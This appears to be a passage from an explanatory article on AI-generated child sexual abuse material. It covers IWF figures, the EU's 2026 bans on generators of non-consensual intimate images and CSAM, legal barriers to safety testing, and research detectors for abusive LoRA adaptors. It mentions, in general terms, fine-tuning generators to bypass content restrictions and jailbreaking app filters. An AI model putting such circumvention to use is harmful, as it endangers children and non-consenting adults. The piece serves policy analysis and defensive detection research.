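The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, reports in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* that it found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Some showed children under two. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the Foundation removed 426 items between January and October 2025, about twice as many as a year before, and that its count of images of children aged two or under rose from 5 in 2024 to 92 in 2025.

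These numbers are much smaller than the 23,000 images of children in the Grok estimate, but they measure different things. The Foundation counts abuse material that its analysts have found and assessed, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated all sexualised images from one product, including those showing swimwear. The Foundation's figures are still a better guide to the trend than NCMEC's 1.5 million AI-linked reports for 2025, most of which came from Amazon's scan of its training data. MIT nonetheless described those in July as reports of "AI-generated CSAM".

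The Foundation's figures don't identify a cause, because an offender might have used a commercial chatbot, an open-weight generator, or a version of one that somebody had fine-tuned. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested five open generators, some with built-in safety mechanisms and some that hobbyists had fine-tuned to get around content restrictions. All five could produce violent and stereotyped pictures, and the hobbyists' versions were especially likely to produce sexually explicit pictures when prompted. The output of a model fine-tuned in this way may reveal more about the fine-tuning than about the original developer's training data.

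### The EU's new bans

Lawmakers can also regulate what a system produces without first proving what its developer trained it on. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does this by adding two bans to the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or alter CSAM, as a 2011 EU directive defines it.

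Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an unofficial guide, says systems already on the market are not exempt.

Under the bans, nobody may put a system on the EU market if its purpose is to make such material. The bans also apply to any other system that meets two conditions. Its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" must make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without "significant technical modification". It must also lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent the material reliably and to correct misuse.

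Suppose a company sells an app for trying on clothes. If users can upload a colleague's holiday photograph, ask for a nude version and usually get one, the company can't avoid the ban by saying it only intended the app for fashion. The ban would also apply if users could get such images through a well-known trick for bypassing the app's filter, because under the Regulation's preamble, providers should allow for foreseeable circumvention.

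It is less clear whether the ban applies when someone fine-tunes an open-weight model to produce the material. The ban doesn't cover results that need a significant technical modification, but a hobbyist can fine-tune an image generator with a few pictures and little money. Regulators or courts will have to decide whether such fine-tuning counts as significant. The preamble also says that a provider's response to misuse need only be reasonable for the way it released the system, such as an open-source release.

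Training data plays only a small part in these rules. The preamble lists "data cleaning" as one measure a provider might use, along with refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and limits on use. A company could clean its data carefully and still break the law if its product readily undressed people in images. It could also comply without cleaning its data at all if its filters worked well enough, though it might break other laws by possessing illegal files.

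The ban on intimate images leaves out much of what Grok produced. It covers images of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the preamble expressly excludes partly nude images that show neither. The ban would therefore usually not apply to a picture that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini without her consent, though it probably would if the bikini were transparent.

### Objections from digital rights groups

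*The AI Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, criticises the bans on behalf of nine organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now. EDRi published it in June, after negotiators had agreed the text but before the Regulation became law. The groups accept that the harms are "real and severe". They worry that the ban on intimate images relies on vague concepts of intimacy and sexual content, and that companies will block lawful material to be safe. Sex workers, sexual health educators and security researchers could lose access to useful tools.

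They also object to holding a company liable only because someone jailbroke its general-purpose system. The final text partly addresses this objection, because a single success with an obscure prompt is hardly a "reproducible" result and a company with good safeguards has a defence. But a company can't know in advance how many successful jailbreaks a regulator will tolerate. AlgorithmWatch (2026), one of the nine, had proposed in April that the ban apply only to systems whose providers neither had adequate safeguards nor corrected misuse. The final text appears stricter, because providers are expected to do both.

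EDRi's objection to the focus on body parts has some force in the Grok case. The groups argue that consent is the real issue for adult victims. The woman in the ordinary bikini didn't consent either, but the ban depends on how much of her body the picture shows. A test based only on consent would protect her, but it would also cover many more images and so increase the risk of overblocking that worries EDRi.

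The groups also object that lawmakers added the new bans to a bill that was supposed to simplify the AI Act, when the Act already allowed the Commission to propose bans after a yearly review. Their other complaint is that EU companies can still build and export systems that they may not sell in the EU.

### When testing is a crime

A provider has to show that its safeguards work. The EU preamble treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Companies normally test a safeguard by asking the model for prohibited material and checking the output, but with CSAM this test may be a crime.

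*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) states that even trying to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States, regardless of intent or success. An American developer that wants to stay within the law can therefore check whether its model generates adult nudity and whether it generates clothed children, but has to guess from those results whether the model would combine them.

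The EU's ban makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, which protects people who have a legitimate reason to handle such material. According to the preamble, legitimate reasons include testing whether a system complies with the ban. Because the Regulation doesn't create the defence itself, a company's testers could be safe from prosecution in one EU country but not in another.

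The British government proposed going further in November 2025, with a legal defence for authorised people who test AI models for CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Hanson, the minister responsible, said that testers would have to meet strict conditions and that Parliament would have to approve the detailed regulations (Hansard, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

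The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April. The Act creates an offence covering image generators made to produce child sexual abuse material, so a tester without permission could break the law just by having one. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power for a minister to let relevant organisations possess these generators for purposes such as finding out what they can do. The Act doesn't give every AI company permission to test.

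The defence may not be usable yet. In July, the law firm DWF's guide *Crime and Policing Act* said that the Act was not fully in force and that some parts needed further regulations. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marks some provisions as prospective, which usually means they have never come into force. DIGIT was therefore premature in reporting in 2025 that the government had "approved" charities and technology firms to test models.

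Congress could create a similar safe harbour, a promise not to prosecute testers who follow set rules, but American law had no such exception in July 2026, when MIT described generating CSAM as illegal regardless of intent. The argument for one is that developers can't reliably fix weaknesses they aren't allowed to look for. The main objections are that testers would create new abuse images, some of which might resemble real children, and that offenders might pose as testers. Britain authorises particular testers, which deals with the second problem better than a general exemption would. An American law would also have to set rules for what testers do with the images, because providers normally have to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC and keep a copy.

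### Testing a model without making an image

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who include researchers at MIT and Thorn, have found a way around part of this problem. They examine LoRA adaptors, the small files of weight changes that people share to give an image generator a new style or subject. Offenders use adaptors to produce abuse images, sometimes of particular children. Operators of websites that host adaptors want to catch the ones used for abuse before anyone downloads them.

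The method, called Gaussian probing, relies on how these generators work. A generator starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until a picture emerges. The researchers add the adaptor to the generator, give it noise with no prompt, and record the activity in a middle layer at each step. They never convert the result into a picture. If $H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$ is the activity at step $t$ for adaptor $\Delta$ and noise sample $\nu_j$, they average it over $T$ steps and $m$ samples:

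$$\Phi(\Delta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

The result is a list of numbers that describes how the adaptor has changed the generator. A simple classifier then learns to use these lists to tell harmful adaptors from harmless ones.

A classifier like this can easily learn the wrong feature. If all the harmful adaptors were trained on the same collection of pictures, it might recognise that collection's style instead of its content. The researchers therefore trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, using several datasets and many training settings, and tested the classifier on datasets it had not been trained on. In some of these tests, a simpler method that used the weights directly scored higher than Gaussian probing, but the researchers found that it was partly recognising datasets.

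*New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a July 2026 WebWire press release, reports that the method identified real CSAM adaptors with 100% accuracy in the most important test. The researchers obtained the adaptors through organisations authorised to hold them.

That is an impressive result, but on a busy website most flags could still be false alarms, as in Amazon's scan. CivitAI, a popular site for sharing adaptors, has reported that users trained hundreds of thousands of them in one month. Suppose a site receives 300,000 adaptors, of which 30 are made to generate CSAM, and the method catches all 30 but wrongly flags one harmless adaptor in 1,000. The site would have about 300 false alarms, ten for every correct flag. Reviewers could handle that number, though they couldn't lawfully check a flag by generating pictures.

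The method also tests only whether someone fine-tuned an adaptor directly on the forbidden material. It isn't designed to catch a user who combines two harmless adaptors, one for children and one for nudity. It doesn't measure what an unmodified generator can do either, so a developer couldn't use it to show that a new model is safe.

### Reading the weights directly

A second method examines an adaptor's weights without running the generator. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute describe it in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. They first looked at the descriptions of 63,288 adaptors on a large hosting site. Only 21% came with detailed training records, and uploaders can write whatever they like in a description, so a site can't rely on training records or descriptions.

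The weights are harder to disguise. In a simplified model of an adaptor that teaches one subject, the change to a grid of weights is

$$\Delta W=\gamma\,w a^{\top}$$

where $a$ is the cue that activates the adaptor, $w$ is what it adds to the picture, and $\gamma$ is its strength. A standard calculation recovers the direction of $w$ whatever the values of $a$ and $\gamma$. An uploader who changes the trigger word or the adaptor's strength therefore leaves this direction alone.

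To test the idea, Africa and colleagues trained 957 harmless adaptors on subjects such as faces, birds and textures. Among the 300 trained on faces, a classifier distinguished those trained on children, young people and adults with a score of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It sorted all 957 by subject about as well as Gaussian probing did, with much less computing.

The researchers used age as a lawful stand-in for CSAM and never tested the method on an illegal adaptor. A detector for children's faces would flag an adaptor a parent made for family portraits, so a website would need other evidence, such as signs of sexual content, before acting. Suriyakumar and colleagues' test on real CSAM adaptors provides more direct evidence, but few laboratories could lawfully repeat it.

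Methods like these could also help in court. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law* says that investigators who want to show that a model is itself illegal must find evidence that someone specialised it for making CSAM. A detector could supply some of that evidence without producing more abuse images. It would be much less useful in Jane Doe's case against xAI, because Grok is a complete commercial model rather than a shared adaptor, and only the company has its weights and training records.
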